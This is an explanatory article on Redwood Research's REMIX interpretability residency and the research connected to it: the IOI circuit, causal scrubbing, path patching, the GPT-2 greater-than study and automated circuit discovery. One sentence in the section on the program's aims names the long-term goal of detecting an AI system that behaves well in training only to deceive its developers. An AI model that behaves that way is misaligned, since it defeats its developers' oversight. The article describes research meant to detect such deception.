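# REMIX: Redwood Research's mechanistic interpretability program of winter 2022 to 2023

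## What REMIX was and how it was run

REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, was a paid research residency hosted by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on technical AI safety, in Berkeley, California, in the winter of 2022 to 2023. Participants did mechanistic interpretability research, which explains a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. They tried to work out how small language models produce particular behaviors, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Redwood describes REMIX on its website as a month-long program first run that winter.

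Redwood was young and small for a program of this size. It started in 2021, and according to *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, an anonymous assessment published in spring 2023, its research staff had varied between 6 and 15 full-time equivalents over the previous two years. It first focused on adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. By autumn 2022 it had shifted much of its effort to interpretability and planned to bring in 30 to 50 outsiders to help.

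### The worked example: indirect object identification

Most of the planned research concerned GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Like today's large language models, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each position in the text has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which the model's layers read and add to in turn. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, giving some positions more weight than others, and the MLP transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into logits, which are the scores for each possible next token before they are converted to probabilities.

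A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for most of one behavior. Redwood's main example came from indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", GPT-2 small predicts "Bob". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

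To see whether a head mattered, the researchers knocked it out. They replaced its output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. That keeps the grammar and wipes out the information about which name occurs twice. Working backward from the logits, they arrived at 26 heads that together carry out a simple procedure:

1. At the second "Alice", some heads detect that the name has already occurred. Among them are induction heads, which normally continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token earlier.
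2. At the end of the sentence, four "S-Inhibition Heads" pick up that signal and steer the next group away from both mentions of Alice.
3. Three "Name Mover Heads" attend to the name that remains and raise its logit.

In the middle step, the heads mostly pass along the position of the first "Alice" in the sentence, which matters more than the name itself. Wang and colleagues compared this to a pointer in programming, which holds the location of a piece of data instead of a copy of it.

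With everything outside the circuit knocked out, the 26 heads still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference. If the model finds the answer by spotting the repeated name, as the researchers proposed, then repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence that repeated it, such as one saying that Bob (the correct name) had a good day, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra mention of the wrong name had no such effect. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

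To check for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads at once. This should have left nothing to copy "Bob" to the output, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers labeled the eight most influential "Backup Name Mover Heads". Before the knockout, four of the eight had closely resembled the regular Name Movers, while two had been copying the wrong name. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they did not settle the question. This compensation is a serious problem for anyone who explains models by removing parts, because a head can do most of a task normally and still look dispensable when it is removed.

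A search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The effects differed by up to 3.09 in logit difference, nearly as large as the whole behavior. The account also left the MLPs largely unexplained, although knocking out all of them after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task. So REMIX participants were to imitate a detailed, partly successful explanation of one behavior in one small model.

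### The announcement and its aims

Max Nadeau, Xander Davies, Buck Shlegeris and Nate Thomas opened applications on 27 October 2022 with *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*. Thomas was Redwood's chief executive, and Shlegeris was its chief technology officer and a coauthor of the IOI paper.

The organizers wanted research results. Redwood had various findings about IOI in GPT-2 small but did not know how often they applied to other models or tasks, and Nadeau and colleagues thought more such studies would help answer that. They hoped for surprises comparable to the pointer result, a better sense of how good the existing techniques were, and enough examples to guide the development of software that would support or automate the work. They also wanted to train people, some of whom Redwood might hire, and to practice running a large research collaboration,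 since they thought AI safety might someday need a huge one.

The relative weight of these aims is not entirely clear. Shlegeris estimated that the research would be worth the money spent on the program and probably the organizers' time. But he saw strong reasons to doubt that a big group could make progress this way, and he said the decision to run the program rested partly on the training and experience it would provide. He also cautioned that Redwood had so far chosen behaviors it expected to be easy to explain. The long-term goal, far more ambitious than anything on the program's schedule, was to tell apart two AI systems that behave identically throughout training when one of them behaves well only to deceive its developers.

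Redwood's argument for running REMIX that winter was that it now had a way to test proposed explanations. The field had previously lacked a clear test, so Redwood had expected many people working in parallel to produce unreliable results. The new method, causal scrubbing, resamples everything an explanation treats as irrelevant and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Although causal scrubbing can only reject explanations, not confirm them, the organizers expected it to make reviewing participants' work much more efficient.

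The organizers also pointed to worked examples, none of which were public when applications opened. Besides IOI, Redwood had studied induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, and a small transformer trained to classify strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Wang and colleagues had evaluated their IOI circuit by their own criteria, not causal scrubbing, so the evidence that causal scrubbing worked in practice came from the other two studies, whose models were much simpler than GPT-2 small. Redwood had also built a library for rewriting a model's computation and intervening in it, which the organizers said allowed experiments that would be painful and error-prone with other tools.

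### Places, pay and selection

Nadeau and colleagues expected to accept 30 to 50 people, most of them for December, January or both. The minimum stay was a month, and they preferred applicants who could stay longer. Redwood would cover housing and travel and pay participants for their time. The organizers didn't say how much, but they promised to explain the payment structure before anyone had to commit. Some participants would lead teams. They would arrive early to learn the tools, stay for about two months and advise the others.

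Applicants needed no experience in interpretability, but they did need basic Python, some linear algebra and familiarity with a numerical library such as PyTorch. Anyone who did not understand transformers would first have to work through preparatory material and build one. The organizers were particularly keen on people who had done empirical science in any field, such as economics, biology or physics. They also looked for "something like rigorous curiosity", meaning a drive to think of every way a model might be doing a task and to narrow the list by experiment. The selection process consisted of an application form, programming tests from the assessment company Triplebyte and an interview. The organizers extended the deadline from 8 to 13 November, which gave people about two and a half weeks to apply.

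Redwood could not guarantee work visas, but it was optimistic about arranging work authorization for foreign students at American universities. It said exceptional candidates from elsewhere might be able to participate remotely or start later.

A reader who worked in software on the East Coast of the United States and studied AI in the evenings objected to the format. This reader was the sort of person such programs say they want, but saw no way to attend, because an employer was unlikely to give a junior engineer a couple of months off for something of no value to the company. Another reader replied that it was worth asking, since several of their own software employers would have had no problem with it and one colleague had taken a year off to travel around Europe in a van. The second reader cautioned that this was only anecdotal, and the main objection still holds. Even the minimum, a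 month in Berkeley on a few weeks' notice, suits students and people between jobs far better than people with ordinary jobs, however generous the pay. The organizers did say they might be flexible on dates for exceptional applicants.

### The training week and the research weeks

Redwood modeled the first week on MLAB, its machine learning bootcamp, with a prepared curriculum and participants programming in pairs. Participants in the second of MLAB's two rounds rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.2 out of 10 on average. Chris MacLeod worked on curriculum development for both MLAB and REMIX, according to MacLeod's staff profile at FAR.AI (2026). An organizer wrote that REMIX participants, unlike those in MLAB, should already know PyTorch.

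The approximate schedule began on Monday with the software. Participants would learn to read out what individual attention heads produce and to run simple interventions. On Tuesday they would reproduce known results about induction heads in a small language model, and on Wednesday they would apply causal scrubbing to the same heads. On Thursday they would repeat some of Redwood's causal scrubbing results on the parentheses model, and on Friday part of the IOI work. This order suited beginners because Redwood already had answers for most of the exercises, so participants could check that they were using the tools correctly before they turned to a behavior that nobody had explained.

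After that they would work in small groups. The announcement didn't say who would choose the problems, but an organizer told a reader who asked that applicants didn't need to bring research plans and that Redwood staff would direct the research by default. Each group would explore how a model, probably GPT-2 small, performs some behavior, then form a hypothesis, test it with causal scrubbing and refine it. Participants would also present their findings and criticize those of other groups.

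In October, the organizers planned to hold an internal review and to require causal scrubbing for all serious research that participants submitted to it. Exploratory work would be free to use any technique. They also suggested, less firmly, a shared wiki of observations about parts of models, further training days, and staff working full time on the tools. It is uncertain how much of this they carried out.

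Nadeau and colleagues used the compensation effect to warn applicants how tricky the work would be. They wrote that removing the influence of the IOI circuit had surprisingly little effect on the model's performance. The experiment in the IOI paper removed only the Name Mover Heads, so it does not show that GPT-2 small can do without the whole circuit, though the practical lesson for a newcomer is much the same.

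### Who took part

In the weeks before the program, an organizer told readers to expect a few early arrivals, grouped so that they could do the training week together, and a big final cohort in January. The only published figure for the actual cohort's size comes from *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, whose anonymous authors include one senior and one junior safety researcher. They wrote that Redwood had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior staff for REMIX. The announcement gave the same range, so they may have repeated the planned size rather than an actual count. But they had shown Redwood a draft and thanked it for corrections, and the figure stayed in. If it is right, participants outnumbered Redwood's researchers by at least two to one, even if the research staff is taken at its largest size.

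Few participants are named in public sources. Nanda (2023), in *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*, identifies Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain, who were studying memorization in GPT-2 small. During REMIX, Oliver Hayman worked on an early prototype of a tool for finding circuits automatically. Haoxing Du, who has studied the network behind the Go program Leela Zero, mentioned another group without naming its members. That group looked into a problem related to counting liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones in Go, but did not get very far.

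Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who was not on Redwood's staff, held advising calls with several REMIX teams. On 4 February 2023 he published a recording of his call with Barton and Jain, with their agreement. Nanda thought detailed feedback from a more experienced researcher was one of the best ways to improve, and he released the recording to test whether feedback given to one team would be useful to other people.

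After finishing the month, one participant wrote in a two-sentence public note that they had learned from REMIX that sometimes "life can just be an order of magnitude better". The note does not describe the work done there.

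## Causal scrubbing and the software participants used

The organizers' planned internal review depended on causal scrubbing. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) described the method and Redwood's first two trials of it. Until then, researchers had usually tested an explanation by removing parts of the model, and they designed a new test for each study. A reviewer had to understand both the explanation and the behavior in depth to judge whether the test was good.

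### How the test works

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a simple diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the model. Any unmatched part is, according to the hypothesis, irrelevant to the behavior. The matching also determines which inputs are interchangeable at each part. If an attention head carries only the answer to a yes-or-no question, its activation on one input should work as well as its activation on any other input with the same answer.

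Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that receives three numbers. Suppose its task is to say whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A carries whether the first number is above 3, part B carries whether the second is, part C carries nothing useful, and part D combines A and B into the output. With invented inputs, one round of the test goes like this:

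1. The algorithm draws a reference input, (5, 2, 7). The right answer is yes, and the algorithm will grade the model against that answer.
2. It begins at the output, part D. Only the "yes" should matter there, so it draws another input with the same answer, (1, 8, 4).
3. It works back to A and B. In (1, 8, 4) the first number is not above 3, so A can run on any input with that property, such as (2, 0, 9). The second number is above 3, so B can run on (6, 4, 1).
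4. C runs on an input drawn completely at random.
5. D combines these activations, and the algorithm compares the output with the right answer for (5, 2, 7).

In a deeper model, the algorithm repeats the third step, part by part, until it reaches the input. By the end, no activation in the model comes from the reference input, but the output should still be "yes" if the hypothesis is right. Over many rounds, the algorithm makes every kind of swap the hypothesis permits and averages the loss, a measure of prediction error.

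The researchers then compare this scrubbed loss with the loss of the intact model and with a baseline. The usual baseline is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the right answers, which corresponds to knowing nothing about how the model works. The score is:

loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − intact loss) / (baseline loss − intact loss)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the intact loss is 0.2, the baseline loss is 1.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.5. Scrubbing adds 0.3 to the loss, and the gap between the intact model and the baseline is 1.0, so the hypothesis recovers 70% of that gap. The score can exceed 100% or fall below zero. Chan and colleagues use it to compare hypotheses and warn against reading it as a true fraction.

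Earlier researchers had often set a part's activation to zero or to its average. Chan and colleagues prefer resampling ablation, which uses the activation from another real input, because it removes the link to the current input while keeping the activation within its normal range. They give the hypothetical example of a model, trained with dropout, whose third module takes over when the second is switched off. If a researcher sets the second module to zero, the third compensates and the second appears unimportant. If the researcher resamples the second module, it stays on and supplies wrong information, so performance drops and shows that the module matters. The backup heads in the IOI circuit can similarly make the heads they replace appear less important, but the example does not show that resampling would have prevented this.

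### Results on known circuits

The two-layer model in Redwood's induction test had eight attention heads in each layer. In a text that mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head predicts "ley". On the standard account, a head in the first layer stores at each position which token came before it, so the position of "ley" records that "urs" preceded it. At the second "urs", the induction head attends to that position and copies "ley" from it.

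The head chooses where to attend by matching the query at the current position against the key at each earlier one, then copies the values from the positions it attends to. The standard account implies that queries and values come straight from the tokens and keys come from the previous-token head. Chan and colleagues tested this account at tokens after which induction tends to help. The intact model's loss was 0.160. Running the two induction heads on unrelated text raised it to 0.213, which served as the baseline.

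| Hypothesis about what the induction heads use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 35% |
| Also the average attention of first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 76% |
| Also the full behavior of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but with those three heads feeding the queries as if they always attended to the current token | 86% |
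| The same, with exceptions in the previous-token head for quotation marks, periods and a few short words | 89% |

The hypothesis with the highest score, 91%, is rather vague because it exempts four heads from the test. Chan and colleagues were happy with the score but not with how little the hypothesis specified, so they went on to the last two versions. The 35% did not surprise them. They had asked some of the researchers who did the original work on induction heads to guess the figure, and the guesses were roughly right.

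The parenthesis classifier had three layers with two heads each and was almost perfect on the random strings in the test. One way to do this task is to read the string from right to left, adding one for each closing parenthesis and subtracting one for each opening one. The string is balanced if the tally ends at zero and never drops below it. Redwood first hypothesized that two heads check the final tally and a third checks that the tally never drops below zero. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. The score rose to 93% when the researchers added to the hypothesis that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Chan and colleagues point out that no one could have inferred from the 88% alone that something was missing. A much more detailed hypothesis, which also covered how earlier parts of the model produce these signals, recovered 72%.

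That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. The scrubbed loss was 1.22, but a rule that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a 26% probability would have a loss of only about 0.57, since about 26% of the strings were balanced. The baseline was as high as 4.30 because the model is so confident that shuffling its answers greatly increases the loss. Redwood's researchers acknowledged the problem but still thought the result meaningful, since the scrubbed model keeps the original's confidence and each mistake therefore adds a lot to its loss. The scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for calling every string unbalanced.

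Alexandre Variengien, a coauthor of the IOI paper, later applied causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit while working at Redwood. When he left all the MLPs alone and scrubbed every attention head outside the circuit, the model kept 50% of its original logit difference on average. In a stricter version, which preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, it kept 22%. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, so results varied widely from sentence to sentence. The circuit, which was the program's main model of a good explanation, did much worse on the program's own test than on the paper's, which had given 87%. However, the paper's test replaced activations with averages and let the heads in the circuit interact freely, so the figures measure somewhat different things.

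### What a high score can hide

If a hypothesis is true, the swaps it permits should not hurt the model's performance, so a large drop counts against the hypothesis. The lack of a drop doesn't show that the hypothesis is true, because a swap can also remove something that was hurting the model, and that gain can offset the loss from a real error elsewhere.

Chan and colleagues constructed an extreme case. A model must guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. Each question is labeled easy or hard. On a hard question, a wrong guess loses 20 points and a right one earns 10, so the model guesses only on easy questions and answers "I don't know" on hard ones, for zero points. Suppose someone tests the false hypothesis that the model outputs the correct answer on hard questions. The algorithm may then replace a hard question with any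 input that should, under the hypothesis, yield the same output. Half the time it picks an easy question on which the model happens to guess the correct bit for the hard one, and the model scores 10 points. The model therefore averages 5 points on hard questions instead of zero, entirely because of replacements that the false hypothesis allowed.

Chan and colleagues say nobody working in good faith would propose that, but a milder version came up in their own work on parentheses. One hypothesis recovered 77%, and more specific versions of it recovered 81% and 84%, although a more specific claim permits more swaps and should normally do worse. They concluded that the improvement was spurious, because drawing parts of an activation from separate inputs had washed out a misleading signal. As a remedy, they proposed having an adversary look for details that change the score a lot when added to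 the hypothesis. This remedy was incomplete because they had no general way to combine two hypotheses that divide up the model differently.

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (March 2023), Scheurer and colleagues tested the method on small hand-built computations whose correct explanations they knew. It often worked well. For a computation that adds four digits in a fixed order, they tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the scrubbed loss was higher when the proposed order was further from the real one.

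Scheurer and colleagues warned mainly about what they call cancellation. Suppose a model adds up a list of numbers but always comes out 2 too high, and the last number is always 1 or −1. Someone tests the false hypothesis that the last number does not matter. Swapping that number leaves the error at 2 half the time, lowers it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 the other quarter. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the model uses the number. They found cancellation more likely when the model performs poorly before any swapping. They made no claim about how often it happens in trained networks, but language models never predict ordinary text perfectly, so the condition is common. They recommended looking at individual examples instead of averages, and Redwood researchers told them they had already started to do so.

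They also showed that a correct hypothesis can still mislead. If a researcher matches a large part of the model to a single step, "sort the list", causal scrubbing cannot reveal which sorting procedure the model uses. It can distinguish between sorting procedures only if the hypothesis breaks the sort into smaller steps.

The post's link to REMIX is limited. Scheurer and colleagues thanked Redwood for computing resources, its implementation of causal scrubbing and "access to REMIX materials", but did not describe their work as a REMIX project. In a reply to the post, one of the developers of causal scrubbing regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses. The developer wrote that it would have been better to describe it as a way to work out a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with what the model does.

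Redwood Research nevertheless wanted to extend its methodology to a larger group working in parallel. A common format and score let a reviewer reject many bad explanations without first fully understanding every behavior. REMIX participants also had no reason to cheat, and Chan and colleagues expected reviewers to spot contrived cases easily. This is a reasonable case for using causal scrubbing as a filter, but it is weaker for honest mistakes, such as the incomplete account that scored 88%.

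Neel Nanda liked the idea but worried that it was too strict about what counts as a real circuit. For example, the standard account of induction scored 35%, though researchers had found it useful. But the low score led Redwood to information that the account leaves out, such as matches on several tokens in a row, so the strictness was useful here. No particular score marks success, which is a harder problem. Chan and colleagues found that scores were "not obviously good or bad, only better or worse relative to others". Nanda also hoped REMIX would show whether causal scrubbing could help find circuits, and how often well-meaning people would end up with false positives. A researcher who had used it replied that it was fairly easy to find circuits by resampling each part in turn, keeping those that mattered most, and then repeating the search among the parts that fed into them.

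### Path patching

Researchers can use path patching to find which routes through a model matter without making a claim about what each part represents. The method replaces the signal along some routes and leaves the others unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced a form of it to measure how one attention head affects another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes from input to output.

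Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. For an input x, the output is:

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times in the formula, once for each route. One route passes through both layers, one through only the second, one through only the first, and one skips both. To test whether the route through both layers matters, the researcher replaces only the first x with a different input and checks whether the output changes. To test a larger hypothesis, the researcher gives the original input to every route that supposedly matters and the same replacement to all the others.

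Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. Path patching takes less computation because it needs only two inputs per comparison, but it can't test a claim such as "this head carries whether the first number is above 3". Their score divides the average change in the output by the change from replacing every route, then subtracts the ratio from one. They recommend measuring the change on each example before averaging, so gains and losses don't cancel.

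They used it to revisit induction in a two-layer model of the same design. The simple account explained 28.2% and their final version 73.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Redwood's earlier 35% and 91%, because the new score counts every deviation on ordinary text, while the old one used average loss at selected tokens. The last part of the gain came from noticing that one of the two "induction" heads also does something cruder that the researchers call parroting, which is raising the probability of words that have already appeared, regardless of what came before them.

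A passage that mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival shows why examples should not offset each other. After the second "Newport", the intact model predicted "Folk" by induction. The patched model was worse at induction, so it did better on "Jazz". Averaging across examples would have counted this improvement in the hypothesis's favor.

The researchers also tried GPT-2 small on prompts that start a numerical range, such as "The organization estimates that 40-". Using a simple automatic search, they found that 8 of the 144 attention heads were enough to recover 98.0% of the behavior, with the MLPs left in place. A study of how GPT-2 small compares years also used path patching. Like causal scrubbing, path patching can't prove a hypothesis, and its results hold only for the kind of text tested.

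### rust-circuit and the course materials

Both methods require a lot of bookkeeping, because each route needs its own copy of the input and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Redwood's library, rust-circuit, represented a model as a graph of computations, which users could rewrite without changing its output. For instance, they could split an attention layer into heads or treat each position in the text separately. They could also divide an activation into the part thought to carry some information and a remainder, then resample only the remainder. To save computation, Redwood's software stored the results of repeated calculations and reused them.

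Redwood's in-house library was powerful but took time to learn. Chan and colleagues warned outsiders that the details of their parenthesis experiments would take time to understand because the code relied on this library.

Chan and colleagues planned to release the framework with exercises and documentation. Redwood did make the library public in some form, as PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, lists version 0.4.5 of rust-circuit, though without a description. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also announced an open-source framework for path patching. Redwood gave the course materials to Scheurer and colleagues, which suggests the materials were not generally available in March 2023. It is unclear whether Redwood published the exercises later.

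### Both methods within causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues had already been working on the same problem. They studied neural networks using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a more complicated one. Redwood's team knew this work and considered causal scrubbing importantly different, but forgot to cite it when they first posted the method.

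*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places both methods within that theory. The basic operation is the interchange intervention, which gives part of a network the value it would have on another input. Path patching is a sequence of these interventions. It first computes what the receiving part would get if only the chosen connection carried the other input's signal, then inserts the result into the original run.

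Causal scrubbing fits less neatly into the causal abstraction framework. A full causal abstraction test changes a step in the simple model and the matching part of the network, then checks whether both outputs change in the same way. In the toy example, a researcher would switch "first number above 3" from yes to no in both and check whether the network's answer changes to match the simple model's. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing never changes anything in the simple model and uses it only to choose which inputs to swap. They therefore class it with ablation methods, which can show that a circuit is sufficient for a behavior but do not establish that its parts play the roles described in the hypothesis.

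## How GPT-2 small compares years, and other projects

The best-documented REMIX project is *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible ending. Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu did the work as part of REMIX, which they credit by name, and Alexandre Variengien supervised it during an internship at Redwood. The model relies mostly on its MLPs to compare years, and the IOI study had left the role of MLPs largely unexplained.

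### The task and how to score it

The researchers generated 10,000 sentences from one template, each with a random start year and one of 120 nouns for things that last a while, such as "dynasty", "pilgrimage" or "coma". GPT-2 small's tokenizer splits most years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", but keeps common ones, such as 1700, as a single token. The researchers excluded these single-token years because in ordinary text the model never receives "17" followed by a separate "00".

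They scored the model in two ways. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and p(y) for the probability of the ending y, then:

probability difference = (total p(y) for all y above YY) − (total p(y) for all y up to and including YY)

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

The probability difference, the main measure of success, ranges from −100% to 100%. Cutoff sharpness measures whether the probabilities jump right at the start year. A model could favor later years in general without such a jump.

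GPT-2 small's probability difference averaged 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3%), and its cutoff sharpness averaged 6.0%. Its probabilities rose abruptly after the start year, stayed high for 15 to 20 years and then fell. The researchers suspected that the model had learned from its training data how long wars and dynasties usually last.

### Finding the circuit

Hanna and colleagues made replacement inputs for path patching by copying every sentence and changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, so that 1732 became 1701. A component that normally favors years after 32 then favors years after 01, which pushes the model toward wrong answers such as 15. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a drop in the score points to components that use the start year, not ones that only detect a sentence about dates.

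The researchers worked backward from the logits, using a smaller set of 490 sentences. They first patched the direct route from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs to the logits. MLPs 8 to 11 mattered most, along with one head in layer 9. (The numbering starts at 0, so these are the MLPs of the last four layers.)

But an MLP works at a single position, and the start year comes earlier in the sentence, so other components had to carry the year to the MLPs' position. The researchers repeated their search for each MLP, looking for the components that fed into it. MLP 11 relied mainly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 relied on MLP 8 and the layer 9 head, while MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The resulting circuit has seven heads and four MLPs.

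To check that the circuit was sufficient, they gave the original sentence only to the routes inside it and the 01 version to everything else. This was a demanding test because most of the model received information that pointed to the wrong answer. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original (dividing the two published averages gives 89.0%). The cutoff sharpness was 8%, slightly higher than in the intact model.

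They then reversed the test to see whether the circuit was necessary. When they gave the circuit the 01 sentences and the rest of the model the originals, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning that the model gave more probability to impossible endings than to possible ones. This is what one would expect if the circuit determines the answer, because the circuit was working from a start year of 1701 and the rest of the model could not correct it.

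This circuit begins partway through the model. The researchers also traced the heads' inputs back to the start year, through MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer. At first they found that testing this longer circuit required too many resources, but they tested it in a later version of the paper, and it reached 71.5%, almost as high as the shorter one. They did not explain everything that makes the heads attend to the start year, because the heads' queries, which help determine where they attend, still received the original sentences in the test.

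### How heads and MLPs divide the work

At the end of the sentence, the heads in the circuit attend to the last two digits of the start year. Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the heads do with these digits. This method multiplies a component's output by the matrix that the model uses to produce its logits, to show which tokens the component promotes. The heads mostly promoted the start year itself, such as "32" for 1732. This would be wrong as the model's final answer, but it gives the MLPs the number they need.

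MLPs 9 and 10 promoted the years after the start year. MLP 11 mainly promoted roughly the first 50 of those years, which limits how long the event can last. MLP 8 showed no such pattern and worked mainly through the later MLPs. Performance fell by 14% when the researchers patched MLP 8's direct route to the logits, and by 39% when they patched its routes through other MLPs. The direct route mattered more for MLP 10, where the drops were 56% and 16%. MLP 9 was in between, with drops of 28% and 32%.

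The logit lens skips a rescaling step that the model applies before computing the logits, which could have distorted these results. Hanna and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis by patching direct routes and measuring the change in the logits. The patterns differed only in size.

They also looked inside MLP 10. It has 3,072 neurons, most of which they could patch with almost no effect. None of the important ones could compute greater-than alone, because each neuron has a fixed pattern of years that it raises or lowers, and its activation only scales that pattern. Suppose a neuron raises both 30 and 60 when the start year is 20, as it should. When the start year is 50, it should raise 60 and lower 30, but changing its activation moves both in the same direction.

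Several neurons together can approximate greater-than, though no single neuron can, because their patterns add up and different neurons are active for different start years. The fourth most important neuron always made later years more likely. The third contributed nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but had a distinct pattern for the rest. The top ten summed to a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 and 200 to progressively sharper ones.

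It is less clear what the MLPs use as input. Hanna and colleagues reduced the activations entering the MLPs to two dimensions and found the start years arranged in order along a curve. The outputs of a head in the circuit had the same arrangement, while those of an irrelevant head did not. This shows that the activations contain information about the order of the years, but not that the model uses it to compare them. When the researchers removed those dimensions, performance hardly changed, so GPT-2 small does not depend on them alone.

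### What the circuit does with other sentences

The researchers tried other prompts to see whether the circuit they had found compares numbers in general or works only for a single template. The model did well on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and on prices that range from one amount to another. The same circuit recovered over 90% of the model's performance on both.

The circuit was less complete for rising sequences such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17", where it recovered only 52.7% of the model's performance. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 82.8% according to the paper's main text, although an appendix puts it above 90%.

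GPT-2 small also uses the greater-than circuit where it should not. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be below 32, but the model predicts larger numbers. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. In both cases, patching parts of the circuit improves its answers. This is good evidence that the researchers found the real cause of the behavior, because their explanation accounts for the model's errors as well as its successes.

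On some other prompts, the model did not use the circuit even when it would have helped. For example, given "1732 is smaller than 17", it always repeated "32", and it relied on a different set of heads and MLPs.

Hanna and colleagues suggested that greater-than comparisons are common in the training data, while less-than comparisons are rarer and a small model may lack the capacity for them. Reusing one circuit for several kinds of sentence also saves capacity. Because of this reuse, GPT-2 small is unlikely to have simply memorized an answer for each template, but its errors show that it has no general grasp of arithmetic either. The researchers cautioned that their few examples could not prove that the circuit handles every greater-than comparison in the model.

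In *Google PhD Fellowship*, Hanna later called the study the first application of circuits to math. But other researchers had already explained, in more detail, toy models that they had trained on modular addition. This study was new because it examined a language model that had learned to compare numbers from ordinary text.

### No causal scrubbing

The organizers planned to require causal scrubbing, but the greater-than paper doesn't mention it, even in its appendices. It isn't known whether the project went through the planned internal review, or whether the organizers dropped the requirement.

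Path patching showed which routes mattered, but the claims about what each component does rest on weaker evidence, mostly attention patterns and the logit lens. Causal scrubbing could have tested one of these claims directly. If a head carries only the last two digits of the start year, its activation on a sentence about a war should work equally well in a sentence about a dynasty with the same two digits.

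Later researchers often made the same choice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes finding out whether a path matters as "the now standard circuit discovery problem".

Hanna and colleagues also gave advice on studying other behaviors in this way, which suited REMIX's aim of producing many such explanations. The task should have clear right and wrong answers that the model can give in one step. Each input needs a partner that differs by only a token or two and has a different answer, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The score should respond to small changes in the logits. The paper's final experiments needed little computing power and could all run on a single Nvidia A100 chip in less than 24 hours.

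### Memorization in GPT-2 small

Far less is public about the other projects. In a short introduction to the recorded call with Barton and Jain, Nanda names their topic, memorization, but gives no methods or results. Nanda separately proposed investigating how GPT-2 learned surprising facts, such as people's contact information, in a list of research ideas in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. It is unclear whether Barton and Jain studied such facts.

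### Automated circuit discovery

The program played a clearer part in developing a tool for finding circuits automatically. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without Redwood's support through REMIX. They also credited Hayman's earlier prototype and noted that they had done part of the work at Redwood.

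They observed that researchers usually find circuits in three steps. They choose a behavior and a way to measure it, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch one connection after another to find the ones that matter. The third step takes a great deal of time, and the new tool, ACDC, automates it:

1. ACDC starts with every connection in the model and works from the output back to the input.
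2. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a different input.
3. It measures how much further this moves the model's predictions from those of the intact model.
4. If the change is below a threshold set by the user, it removes the connection permanently. Otherwise it keeps it.

A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit. A researcher still has to work out what the remaining parts do.

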